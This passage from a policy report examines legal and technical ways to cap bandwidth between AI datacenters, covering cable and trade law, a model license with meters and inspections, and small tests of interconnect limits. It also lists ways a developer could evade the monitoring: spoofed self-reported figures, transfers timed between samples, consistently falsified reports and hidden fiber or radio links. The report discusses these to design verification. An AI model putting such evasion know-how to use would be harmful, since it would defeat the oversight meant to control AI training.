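Enforcement at sea would be much harder. Experts at the International Law Association found that a coastal state normally needs consent from the country where a ship is registered before it can act against a foreign ship suspected of planning to damage a cable beyond the territorial sea. The exception is a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest that the state can't protect in any other way. If suspected sabotage doesn't normally justify boarding a ship without that consent, laying a cable with too many fiber pairs is very unlikely to.

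The *Eagle S* case shows how uncertain even the sabotage rules are. Finland suspected the ship, which was registered in the Cook Islands, of damaging a power cable and four data cables outside Finland's territorial sea. Finnish authorities invited it into territorial waters and then arrested it. In October 2025, a Helsinki court treated the damage as an "incident of navigation", which only the ship's country of registration or the sailors' home countries may prosecute. An appeal was pending in June 2026. The International Law Association's experts reject the court's reading for intentional damage, but they still found no general right for coastal states to intervene.

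UNCLOS also contains three duties to protect cables. Each state must:

- make it a crime for its ships or people to break a cable under the high seas, deliberately or through culpable negligence (article 113);
- make a cable owner pay for repairs if it damages another cable while laying or repairing its own (article 114);
- ensure that a shipowner who sacrifices an anchor or fishing gear to avoid a cable can recover the loss from the cable's owner (article 115).

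None of these duties would prevent a government from ordering an operator to switch off wavelengths at a landing station, because the order would not damage the cable. But the International Law Association's experts believe that customary law forbids all states from damaging submarine cables, which would rule out cutting the cable at sea to enforce the same limit.

There is no similar freedom to lay cables across a land border. France and Germany, for instance, each control their own side of the border, subject to the telecom and trade rules below.

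### Powers to stop and suspend traffic

The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, is a binding treaty. Article 34 allows a state to cut off individual private telecommunications that appear dangerous to its security or contrary to its laws, public order or decency, as long as it acts in accordance with its own national law.

This would help a government that already had an interconnect rule. If the law limited a link to 8 Tbit/s and the operator ran it at 32 Tbit/s, the traffic would be contrary to national law, and officials would not have to prove a danger to security. Article 34 requires notice only when a state stops a telegram. The state must then tell the office that sent the message, unless doing so would endanger the state's security.

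Article 35 lets a state suspend all international telecommunication service, or only traffic with certain countries or certain kinds of correspondence, whether incoming, outgoing or in transit. The state must immediately notify every other ITU member through the Secretary-General. A government could therefore try to suspend traffic between AI datacenters while leaving phone calls and email alone. Because the power covers transit, Germany could use it on a French developer's link to Poland that crosses German territory.

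Article 35 probably doesn't apply to a link that a company runs only for itself, because nobody offers it as a service. Article 34 is a better fit because it covers "any other private telecommunications". Neither article mentions slowing traffic down. A state that may cut off a whole link can presumably order a partial cut instead, but the word "suspend" suggests something temporary. It would be safer to put a permanent limit in a national license, and officials could use the ITU powers as support when enforcing it.

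Other articles of the ITU Constitution would affect such a limit:

- Article 36 says that states accept no responsibility toward users, including for damages. A company might still have a claim under national law or an investment treaty.
- Article 37 requires states to protect the secrecy of international correspondence, but lets them pass it to the authorities to enforce national laws or treaties.
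- Article 38 tells states to take the steps needed for "rapid and uninterrupted" international communication.

Article 38 offers the best argument against bandwidth limits, since a permanent cap deliberately slows communication. But the duty is broad, and a country could answer that the rest of its international network still works well. ITU members can settle a dispute by negotiation or arbitration, but arbitration is compulsory only between countries that have joined an optional protocol.

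If officials suspended a link after finding 30 unauthorized wavelengths, their notice under article 35 could have the side benefit of alerting the government at the other end that something was wrong. But every other ITU member would also receive the notice, which a government might not want during a secret investigation.

### Promises to keep markets open

Trade law is a more serious obstacle. The WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS)* is the main global treaty on trade in services, including telecommunications and computing. A paper by a WTO official explains that some GATS rules apply to every service, while others apply only to services a country has listed in its schedule of commitments.

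The most important rule for a bandwidth cap is article XVI, on market access. Where a country has promised full access, it may not limit the number of suppliers or set a numerical limit on the total quantity of a service. In *United States – Gambling* (2005), the WTO's Appellate Body treated a complete ban on an online service as a quota of zero, so a country can't avoid the rule by banning a service instead of limiting it.

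However, a footnote to article XVI exempts limits on the inputs to a service from the rule on quantities. Bandwidth is part of what a telecom company sells when it sells a circuit, but it is an input to computing when a cloud company uses the same circuit to train models for its customers. The same cap might therefore violate the rule for the telecom company but not for the cloud company.

The WTO's *Annex on Telecommunications*, which is part of GATS, also requires a country to give foreign suppliers of any service listed in its schedule access to public telecom networks on reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. These suppliers have a right to use private leased circuits, including across the border, and to connect them with the public network or with another supplier's circuits. A country may attach conditions only for a few purposes, such as protecting the technical integrity of the network,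 and preventing dangerous AI training isn't one of them.

WTO panels enforce the annex. Law Insider's *Annex on Telecommunications Sample Clauses* summarizes a 2004 case that the United States brought against Mexico. The panel found that Mexico had allowed American suppliers to be charged more than a cost-based rate. Mexico had also taken no steps to ensure that foreign-owned companies could use leased circuits for the services it had promised to open.

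But the annex covers networks that a government requires to serve the public, so a cloud company that leases dark fiber in a private deal may not be able to rely on it. US telecom law has a similar gap for private fiber, but this one would favor the regulator, because a limit on such fiber would be less likely to violate the annex.

### How a panel tested the security exception

GATS has two sets of exceptions. Article XIV allows measures necessary for purposes such as protecting human life or public order, as long as they don't discriminate arbitrarily. Article XIV bis allows a country to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including war or another emergency in international relations.

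The words "it considers" suggest that each government can decide for itself. Russia made this argument about the similar exception in the WTO's treaty on goods. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Ukraine challenged Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to reach Central Asia. Russia replied that the restrictions protected its security and that the panel had no jurisdiction.

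In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO panel rejected Russia's argument that the panel lacked jurisdiction, and decided for itself whether there was an emergency. It defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political or economic disputes don't qualify unless they also threaten defense or public order. In finding that there was an emergency, the panel relied partly on a UN General Assembly resolution that recognized the situation between Russia and Ukraine as an armed conflict.

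The panel then left Russia considerable freedom. A government may define its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith and explain them well enough for a panel to see the connection. The less an emergency looks like war, the more specific the explanation has to be. The measure also can't be so remote from the emergency that it's an implausible response. Russia passed these tests, as Mayer Brown's *WTO Issues Ruling in Russia* (2019) reports. A case note, *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, adds that WTO panels rarely clear a country of every charge.

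This ruling concerned goods, but its reasoning has spread to other WTO agreements. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property has a clause with nearly the same wording, reproduced in the Jean Monnet Program's teaching materials (2025). In 2020, another panel applied the test from the Russian case to that agreement in a dispute between Qatar and Saudi Arabia. The panel accepted that an emergency existed, but found no plausible connection between it and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a television pirate. A panel would probably read the GATS exception similarly.

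The United States did worse in December 2022, when panels rejected its security defenses for steel and aluminum tariffs and for a labeling rule on goods from Hong Kong because neither situation was serious enough to be an emergency. General rivalry with China may not be enough to justify a cap on bandwidth between AI datacenters either.

Losing a World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute might not change a country's policy much. *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a post on a trade-law blog, predicted that the United States would not comply with a ruling against its metal tariffs. After the United States lost, it said it would keep the tariffs and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since 2019.

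### A cap between two WTO members

Northland and Southland are two hypothetical WTO members. A Southland cloud company has an AI datacenter in each country and connects them with 10 wavelengths of 800 Gbit/s, or 8 Tbit/s in total. It uses both sites to train models for Northland customers. Northland then limits every link between an AI datacenter on its territory and one abroad to 1 Tbit/s, which leaves the company with one wavelength. In its GATS schedule, Northland has promised full market access and equal treatment for computing and leased circuits.

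Southland would first have to show that the cap affects trade in services, which is easy here because the company sells computing in Northland. Southland's case would be weaker if the company used the link only to train a model for its own research.

Southland could argue that the cap is an unlawful limit on quantity. Northland would answer that bandwidth is only an input to the cloud company's computing service. That answer seems fairly strong in the cloud company's case, but weaker if a Southland telecom company also complained that it could no longer sell 8 Tbit/s circuits to AI datacenters. Northland might then reply that the cap limits each link, not the total quantity of service anyone may sell.

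Discrimination may be a bigger problem. If Northland's own cloud companies can connect two domestic datacenters at 32 Tbit/s, while a Southland company gets only 1 Tbit/s to its home country, the cap favors local business. Northland could avoid much of this by applying the same limit to domestic links. It should also avoid giving allies a higher limit, because GATS normally requires a country to treat all WTO members alike, whether or not it has promised them market access.

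| Version of the cap | Main objection under GATS | Northland's best answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Tbit/s on all AI datacenter links, at home and abroad | It limits how much telecom companies can sell | Bandwidth is an input, and the rule treats everyone alike |
| 1 Tbit/s on links abroad only | It favors domestic companies | Cross-border links pose a special risk |
| 1 Tbit/s to Southland, 8 Tbit/s to allies | It discriminates between WTO members | A security emergency that involves Southland |
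| No AI datacenter links abroad | It amounts to a quota of zero | A security emergency |

If Northland lost these arguments, it could turn to the exceptions. Under article XIV, it might argue that the cap protects human life by making dangerous training runs harder. Southland would probably respond that reports and inspections would protect people just as well with less damage to trade. Southland could also cite DiLoCo and similar methods as evidence that a cap may not work. Northland would need technical evidence that the cap slows the training it worries about.

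The security exception would probably cover the cap if Northland and Southland were close to war and Southland's military used the models. It might also cover a cap that followed a cross-border cyberattack by AI systems, particularly if the attack had damaged essential services. Between two friendly countries in an ordinary year, a general fear of future AI would probably not count as an emergency. If the link supplied a military establishment, Northland could use the exception even without an emergency. In either case, it would have to tell the WTO about the cap as fully as possible.

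Only governments can bring WTO cases, so the cloud company would have to persuade Southland to act. Even if Southland won, a panel couldn't strike down Northland's law. If Northland refused to change it, Southland could eventually seek permission to retaliate, for example with trade restrictions of its own.

### One government, two or many

A unilateral limit is the quickest option. Northland needs nobody's agreement to control the equipment on its own territory, and the link can't run faster than Northland allows. But a developer could keep only a small site in Northland and train across datacenters in Southland and a third country instead. Northland would have no power over the link between those two countries, even if the cable passed over its continental shelf. It would also face any trade complaint alone.

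With matching license conditions, both governments would put the same terms in the licenses for their ends of the link: the maximum lit capacity, how to count it, when the operator must report an upgrade, and how quickly it must respond to an order to cut capacity. They could then compare the reports they receive. If the operator told Northland that it had lit 10 wavelengths and told Southland 14, at least one report would be wrong, and the inspectors would know which link to visit.

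An 1884 convention on telegraph cables, included in the Centre for International Law's *Submarine Cables Documents* (2011), is an old precedent for coordinated landing conditions. Its members promised to insist on suitable safety measures for a cable's route and dimensions when they gave a company permission to land it. These were physical precautions unrelated to message capacity, but each government carried out a shared policy through its own landing permits. Article 42 of the ITU Constitution also leaves room for such arrangements by letting members make special agreements among themselves, as long as these don't cause technical harm to other members' services.

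The United States could use the reciprocity ground in its 1921 cable law, which lets the government withhold or revoke a license to help secure landing or operating rights abroad. The government was already bargaining this way in 1920, when the US Navy stopped Western Union from landing a cable at Miami that would have connected with a British company that held a monopoly in Brazil.

Suppose Southland agreed to license American AI companies' cables only if the United States imposed the same 8 Tbit/s limit at its end. The FCC could refuse to license a cable without the limit, because a refusal would help American companies get landing rights in Southland. The State Department, which has to approve such decisions, could negotiate the matching terms at the same time.

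The reciprocity argument is weaker if the United States wants a limit and Southland does not. Southland would already let American companies land their cables, so refusing a license would not gain those companies any new rights. The FCC would probably have to rely on the law's security ground instead. Reciprocity works best when the other government insists on the limit first, or when both announce it together.

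Even if two governments imposed matching conditions, they couldn't control a link that a developer moved to a third country. And if they allowed 8 Tbit/s between themselves but only 1 Tbit/s to everyone else, other WTO members could complain of discrimination. Offering the higher limit to any country that adopted the same conditions would make the arrangement fairer, but it might not satisfy GATS.

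A treaty could close more of these gaps. Its members could apply one limit at all their landing points, so a developer could not avoid it by moving a datacenter from one member to another. They could agree not to bring WTO cases against each other over the limit, and consent in advance to inspections of each other's cable ships. That consent would provide the legal basis that the International Law Association found missing outside the territorial sea. But a treaty would not bind countries that stayed out, which would keep their freedom to lay cables on the high seas. It would also take longer to negotiate than two matching licenses and achieve little without the countries that have the most AI chips.

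Governments already cooperate on cable security, though not to govern bandwidth. In September 2024, the United States, the EU and 15 other countries endorsed a joint statement in New York that addresses the resilience of undersea cables and encourages the use of trusted suppliers. An EU action plan followed in February 2025, a paper by Southeast Asian defense ministers in October 2025, and a set of principles for defense exchanges in May 2026. According to the International Law Association, these initiatives aim to protect cables, monitor threats and share information, and none of them deals with how much data a cable may carry. China joined neither the New York statement nor the 2026 principles, and the United States did not join the principles.

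## What would an adapted license for a datacenter link look like?

An adapted license would apply to whoever runs the terminal equipment on a link between two AI datacenters. It would cap the link's lit capacity, require permission for most upgrades, and let officials measure the link themselves. Telecom regulators have used most of these powers in some form, but a fixed cap on a private link and meters under government control would be new. Small tests suggest that bandwidth limits can separate training from inference, though at speeds far below those of today's datacenter links.

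### The parts and their precedents

| Part of the license | Closest precedent | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| License for whoever lights the fiber | The FCC's 2026 rule on SLTE owners | Private fiber on land, which in the United States needs a new statute |
| Disclosure of route, fiber pairs and capacity | Cable landing applications | The number of AI chips at each end |
| Equipment register | The Pacific Light agreements | Every transceiver, including spares |
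| Ceiling on lit capacity | FCC control over the activation of TAT-8 | A fixed limit on a company's own link |
| Approval for upgrades | The TAT-8 rule on equipment that fitted more calls into a circuit | Approval for software that speeds up a wavelength |
| Regular reports | Monthly circuit reports for TAT-8 | Traffic between two named sites |
| Inspections | The Pacific Light agreements | Meters that officials control |
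| Order to cut capacity within 24 hours | The Pacific Light agreements | A measured breach as the trigger, and a quick appeal |
| Power to change the terms | The blanket license for SLTE owners | A fixed schedule for reviewing the ceiling |
| Revocation | Cable landing licenses | Loss of permission for the whole corporate group |

The last two powers are already among the eight conditions Akin lists for the FCC's blanket license. The holder must comply with any FCC action that changes its rights under the license, and may lose the license if it breaks the rules. With similar powers, an AI regulator could lower a ceiling when training methods changed and withdraw permission from an operator that ignored the new limit.

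### A 500 km link within one country

Suppose an AI developer has two sites 500 km apart, each with 100,000 AI chips. It leases a dark fiber pair and has lit 10 of 40 possible wavelengths at 800 Gbit/s each, so the link runs at 8 Tbit/s in each direction. A new law requires a license for any link above 100 Gbit/s between large AI sites. The regulator sets a ceiling of 1 Tbit/s in each direction, a figure chosen here only for illustration.

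**Who applies.** The developer applies, because it decides how many wavelengths to light. The fiber company only has to confirm who leases the pair.

The law should specify exactly when the duty to hold a license begins. INCOMPAS (2026) complains that the FCC's SLTE rule doesn't make clear whether a company needs a license as soon as it signs an IRU or only when its equipment enters commercial service. It also asks whether the rule covers a customer that hires another company to own and run the equipment. For a datacenter link, the duty could begin when the developer signs the lease, so officials would hear about the link before anyone installed equipment. If a contractor owned the equipment, the developer would still hold the license and would have to name the contractor.

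The license application would disclose the link's route, number of fiber pairs, and lit, available and design capacity. It would also list how many AI chips each site has, which other sites each one connects to, and every company that can change the equipment through repairs, software updates or remote diagnostics. FDD (2026) recommends that the FCC collect similar information about submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE), because a vendor with privileged access can expose even a trustworthy owner to risk.

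The developer registers the 20 transceivers for its ten wavelengths by serial number, along with any spares, the racks that hold them and the amplifiers on the route.

**How the ceiling works.** The developer has to switch off nine wavelengths, which leaves 800 Gbit/s. It could add one slower wavelength of 200 Gbit/s to use its full allowance. It removes the 18 surplus transceivers, and inspectors seal the empty slots. The ceiling applies to the combined capacity of all routes between the two sites, so the developer can't exceed it by sending traffic through a third building.

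This would slow transfers even for a developer with no plans to train across both sites. Copying 10 petabytes, which takes under three hours at 8 Tbit/s, would take about 28 hours.

Each month the developer reports its lit capacity, the hours each wavelength was on, and how much data was sent and received. It reports a broken seal or a failed meter within 72 hours, the same deadline that applicants for the FCC's fast track accept for reporting security incidents.

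**Which changes need approval.** A license that required permission for every repair would annoy engineers and teach officials very little. The rules could separate routine work from changes that make a faster link possible:

| Change | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Replace a failed transceiver with the same model | Report the new serial number within three days |
| Add the 200 Gbit/s wavelength | Give 30 days' notice and wait for any objection |
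| Install a spare transceiver, even if it stays off | Get approval |
| Use new software to raise a wavelength from 800 to 1,200 Gbit/s | Get approval, which the regulator would refuse here |
| Light another fiber pair or connect a third AI site | Get approval |

The regulator's own staff may inspect either site without notice. They compare serial numbers with the register, check the seals, and trace every fiber that leaves the building. They also maintain a meter on the licensed fiber pair.

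Suppose the meter shows five wavelengths, or 4 Tbit/s, one night, which breaches the license's ceiling. The regulator orders the developer to return to the ceiling within 24 hours and sends inspectors to both sites. The developer can appeal but has to obey the order in the meantime. If the logs show that a technician caused the breach by mistake during a repair, a warning may be enough.

The penalty for a deliberate breach should match what the company gains from it. Suppose each chip costs $2 an hour to rent. Renting the 200,000 chips at the two sites would then cost $9.6 million a day, so a $1 million fine would equal two and a half hours of their use. The fine should therefore rise with both the excess capacity and the time it was on. The regulator could also exclude the company from simpler forms of permission, as the FCC does with its blanket license. According to Akin, the FCC excludes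 companies that have broken the terms of a cable landing license in the last 20 years. Twenty years would be a very long punishment in AI for a single short breach, so a few years might be more reasonable for a first offense.

### The same link across a border

Now suppose the two sites are in different countries, Northland and Southland. The two governments have agreed on matching license conditions, with the same application form and ceiling. The developer needs both governments' approval to add a wavelength, but either government can order a cut.

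The regulators first have to measure bandwidth in the same way. A wavelength that delivers 800 Gbit/s of data carries more than 800 Gbit/s in total, because the equipment adds bits to correct errors. If Northland counted only the data and Southland counted all the bits, honest reports would disagree every month.

With one method, they can compare the reports line by line. In June, the developer's two sites file the following figures (a petabyte, or PB, is a million gigabytes):

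| Item | Northland site | Southland site | What the regulators make of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelengths lit | 1 | 1 | The reports agree |
| Hours in operation | 720 | 716 | Probably maintenance, so they ask for the log |
| Data from Northland to Southland | 180 PB sent | 179 PB received | A small counting difference |
| Data from Southland to Northland | 410 PB received | 190 PB sent | At least one figure is wrong |

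One 800 Gbit/s wavelength can carry at most about 259 PB in each direction in a 30-day month, so the Northland site couldn't have received 410 PB over it. Either someone made a mistake or the developer used at least one more wavelength. The regulators would do best to inspect both sites on the same day, before staff at one could warn the other.

This comparison would catch mistakes and careless cheating, but the same developer writes both reports and could falsify them consistently. A meter would help more, because each wavelength has to reach both countries and Northland can count them all at its own end, even if Southland's officials are helping the developer cheat.

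Northland would still depend on Southland for facts about the other site, such as how many chips it has and whether it connects to a third site. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that countries could not verify compliance with rules on datacenter computation today but probably could after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes would put special verification hardware in datacenters and add a separate datacenter, checked by both sides, where they could run sensitive tests without revealing secrets. The two-country license is much simpler because it requires verifying only the speed of one link, so Northland couldn't use it to learn what Southland's chips are computing.

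### Registration, blanket license or individual approval

A government could choose a weaker or stronger version of this license. Under registration, the developer only has to tell the regulator about the link and keep the entry up to date. A blanket license permits all links that meet published conditions, including the ceiling. Individual approval, as in the 500 km example, requires the regulator to decide on each link.

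| | Registration only | Blanket license with conditions | Individual approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden on the developer | A short form and updates | Reports, inspections and a ceiling, but no wait | An application and possibly a long wait |
| What officials learn | Who runs the link, where it goes and its stated capacity | Measured capacity too, if the conditions include a meter | Also the developer's plans, before the link opens |
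| What they can stop | Nothing except a failure to file | Capacity above the ceiling | The link itself |

Part of the cable industry wanted registration. INCOMPAS argued that the 1921 Act doesn't allow the FCC to license SLTE owners, and suggested a notification system if the agency needed more oversight. Notification would take little work, since the FCC expects even its much more detailed capacity report to take a company about 20 hours a year. With a register, an AI regulator could count links, which it needs to do before choosing a ceiling, but it would have no power to slow a link down.

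The FCC's estimates for its 2026 order give a rough idea of what a blanket license would cost. The whole order would cost companies $28.5 million once and $10.7 million a year, including cybersecurity. The United States has more than 90 submarine cable systems (Trusty, 2026, *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*), so the average is a little over $300,000 per system at the start and almost $120,000 a year. A blanket license alone would cost less, because these figures cover obligations on cable owners as well as SLTE owners.

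INCOMPAS says the FCC has vastly underestimated the cost of further conditions it is considering, but gives no estimate of its own. Even several times the FCC's figure would be small for the developer in the example, whose chips are worth $9.6 million a day. The lost bandwidth would probably cost the developer far more than the paperwork.

INCOMPAS makes a stronger case against having cable owners enforce the conditions. The FCC has asked whether owners should use their contracts to make customers with SLTE follow the rules. INCOMPAS says an owner can reserve the right to audit a customer or suspend its service, but checking compliance would mean seeing confidential information about a company that may be a competitor. It also cites a 2004 D.C. Circuit decision that agencies may not hand their decisions to private parties without clear authority from Congress. An AI regulator should therefore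 ask fiber companies who leases their strands, but do the inspections itself.

Individual approval would give officials the most information but take much longer. TIA's *Modernizing Subsea Cable Oversight*, from a trade association of telecom suppliers, says that cable licensing used to take around nine months and now sometimes takes well over three years. ITIF's *Comments to the FCC Regarding Submarine Cable Landing Licenses* (2025), from a technology think tank, also criticizes reviews that last years and warns that the delays weaken network security. Both groups favor lighter rules, but the Pacific Light and Anjana cases support their complaint about delay.

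Some of the burden comes from overlapping rules, which a regulator can avoid. NTIA (2025) cautioned the FCC against license duties that repeat what companies already promise Team Telecom. INCOMPAS wants companies to be able to replace several older agreements with one standard set of terms. A developer with ten datacenter links would have the same problem if each license had its own deadlines and definitions.

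The regulator could also combine the three approaches by registering every link above 100 Gbit/s, giving a blanket license to those below the ceiling, and requiring individual approval above it. The developer in the example could then run at 800 Gbit/s without waiting, and apply separately if it wanted to return to 8 Tbit/s. Officials would spend most of their time on the few links above the ceiling.

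### Tests of interconnect limits

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by two MIRI researchers, estimates how low a bandwidth limit could go. It assumes that each isolated group of chips holds 128 H100s and that the model is Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. To train the model at full speed, each group would have to exchange gradients at 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. Running the finished model for users would take about 85 kilobytes per second, or 1.5 million times less.

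The researchers then allowed for training methods that need 10,000 times less communication, which reduced the training figure to 13.1 megabytes per second. They suggested capping each group at 1 megabit per second, which would slow even that run about a hundredfold but still exceed the 85 kilobytes (0.68 megabits) per second needed for inference. They also considered splitting the model's layers among 128 groups, which could process about 12.5 tokens (pieces of words) a second under the cap, or 1,250 with heavy compression. Meta's training run processed 2.6 million a second.

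The researchers call the cap illustrative. Under it, a group would need about 75 days just to load the model, so the researchers suggest opening a faster connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours.

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on real chips under the supervision of a MIRI researcher (*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*). They connected two servers, each with two NVIDIA A100 chips, over a 100 Gbit/s link. They then ran further training on two existing language models, generated text, images and video with other models, and measured the traffic between the servers.

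| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second on average |
| Training with DiLoCo | Bursts of about 150 to 200 megabytes per second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second |
| Generating text | About 10 kilobytes per second |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin concluded that a limit of 1 megabyte per second (8 megabits per second) would prevent the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time without affecting inference. DiLoCo reduced total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts still triggered the alarm. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think engineers could install simple monitoring software in a couple of person-weeks.

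The results are encouraging but come from four chips and small models. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the good ones. Most of that work is inference, so a bandwidth limit might miss it. They also did not test production systems at large AI companies. Image generation came close to the limit even in this small test, so a busy service might exceed it without doing any training.

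### Is 1 Tbit/s low enough?

The illustrative ceiling on the 500 km link is 125,000 times the limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose. This is partly because they limited traffic between two servers, while the license would limit traffic between two sites with 100,000 chips each. But even a whole site would need only roughly half a gigabit per second for text, at 85 kilobytes per second for each of its about 780 groups of 128 chips.

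The MIRI estimate can also show how the ceiling would affect training. Suppose the developer trains Llama 3.1 405B with 8,192 chips at each site, about as many in total as the estimate assumes. Each training step takes 6.2 seconds of computing. In each step, each site combines its chips' gradients, then sends the other site a single copy of about 810 gigabytes. The chips may have to wait for this exchange, or the developer may overlap it completely with computing.

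| Lit capacity | Time to exchange gradients | Time per step if the chips wait | Time per step with complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Tbit/s | 0.8 seconds | 7.0 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| 800 Gbit/s | 8.1 seconds | 14.3 seconds | 8.1 seconds |
| 100 Gbit/s | 65 seconds | 71 seconds | 65 seconds |
| 10 Gbit/s | 648 seconds | 654 seconds | 648 seconds |

One site working alone would take 12.4 seconds for the same step because it has half the chips. If the chips had to wait for data to cross the 800 Gbit/s link, joint training would therefore be slower than using one site. If computation and data transfer overlapped completely, joint training would be faster for this model as long as the link carried more than about 520 Gbit/s.

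A ceiling of 1 Tbit/s would therefore be a weak limit on this model, though larger models would need more bandwidth. The regulator could lower the ceiling to 100 Gbit/s and still leave about 200 times the bandwidth that text inference needs. A ceiling would not stop either site from training a model by itself. With 100,000 chips per site, that would be a large training run, so the regulator would need a separate rule for it.

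### What physical measurement adds

In the tests by Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the company being monitored runs the monitoring software on its own servers. They call this "trivially spoofable", because the company controls both the measurement and the report. A security chip could sign the figures to show that nobody had altered them, but the company would also have to prove that the software covered every connection.

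Sampling creates another gap. Their monitor recorded traffic every 15 seconds, so a company could try to send data between samples. To catch this, they added a second alarm for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. A monthly total on a datacenter link would serve a similar purpose. If an independent meter counts all the data, the developer can't hide a large transfer by timing it.

Officials could measure the 500 km link with an optical splitter, which diverts a small part of the light to an instrument they control. The instrument counts the wavelengths and can help check the speed of each. It doesn't need to decrypt the data, and the developer can't change the result by editing a log. But a wavelength can stay lit while carrying almost no data, so the instrument measures lit capacity, not traffic. To measure traffic, officials would need a counter in the network equipment, closer to the developer's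 systems.

The developer could also use a fiber that has no meter, so inspectors would have to trace every fiber that leaves the building and look for radio links. For small groups of chips, the MIRI survey notes that a hidden connection as fast as a 5G phone's might be enough for some distributed training, and suggests metal enclosures that block radio signals. Shielding a whole datacenter would be much harder, although a radio link would also be slow for a site with 100,000 chips.

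Physical limits are more reliable than reports alone. If inspectors remove the surplus transceivers and seal the slots, the developer has to break a seal before it can light another wavelength. The regulator could still easily raise the limit if it later decided that faster links were safe. But the survey points out that a government leaving an agreement could restore the fast equipment just as easily.

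Network taps would reveal more because they record the data itself. A verifier can then rerun some of the work elsewhere to check that the chips did what the company claimed. Rerunning the work could distinguish one type of inference from another, which a bandwidth limit cannot do. But it would require access to customers' questions and the company's models, so developers would probably resist taps much more than an instrument that counts wavelengths.

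### Objections to adapting the rules

The links that carry training data often also carry ordinary cloud traffic, such as backups, video and customers' databases. Neither the MIRI survey nor the 2026 tests examined this mixture. A 100 Gbit/s ceiling might be ample for text inference but far too low for a company that has to copy a bank's records every night.

The regulator could limit the data leaving the AI cluster inside each site, rather than the traffic on the fiber. Backups from ordinary servers could then use the link at full speed. This is closer to what the researchers tested, and it would prevent a developer from hiding gradients in general traffic as long as the meter covered every connection out of the cluster. But it would require more intrusive inspection, deep inside the datacenter, which goes beyond anything in the cable rules. If the regulator limited the whole link instead,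 it would have to keep raising the allowance for ordinary traffic. The FCC cites a TeleGeography estimate that international internet bandwidth has grown by 24% a year, a rate that doubles it in a little over three years.

Training methods that need less communication make any bandwidth limit less effective, so the regulator would have to review the limit often and might eventually need to replace it with other controls.

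Telecom regulators also know little about AI workloads. The reverse problem has already appeared in the SLTE debate, where Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Gets Subsea Cable Security Wrong, Coalition Tells FCC* (2026) reports that the International Connectivity Coalition accused Anthropic of technical errors in its comments on cable security. The coalition opposes licensing SLTE owners, so it had a reason to look for mistakes. Even so, few organizations are likely to be expert in both telecom and AI.

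Most of the daily work, such as counting wavelengths and checking serial numbers, would not require AI expertise. Choosing the ceiling would, because whether 800 Gbit/s is too fast depends on the model, the number of chips and how well the software overlaps communication with computing, as the 405-billion-parameter example shows. An AI agency could set and revise the ceiling while telecom inspectors enforced it. The FCC and Team Telecom already divide cable reviews in a similar way.

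The last objection is political. The FCC now uses its cable rules to speed up construction, partly because of AI. *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (Carr, 2026) describes the agency's agenda as "accelerating the buildout of secure, next-gen infrastructure". The June draft says the faster process will "unleash investment" and the rules will help keep the United States ahead in AI. An agency with these goals would probably set a high ceiling and grant many exceptions.

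The same order adds restrictions, so a regulator can encourage construction and still impose limits. But those limits concern foreign adversaries, and American developers would mostly benefit from them. A bandwidth ceiling would restrict the companies the FCC is trying to help. Congress would have to write the ceiling's purpose into the statute and probably give the decision to another agency.
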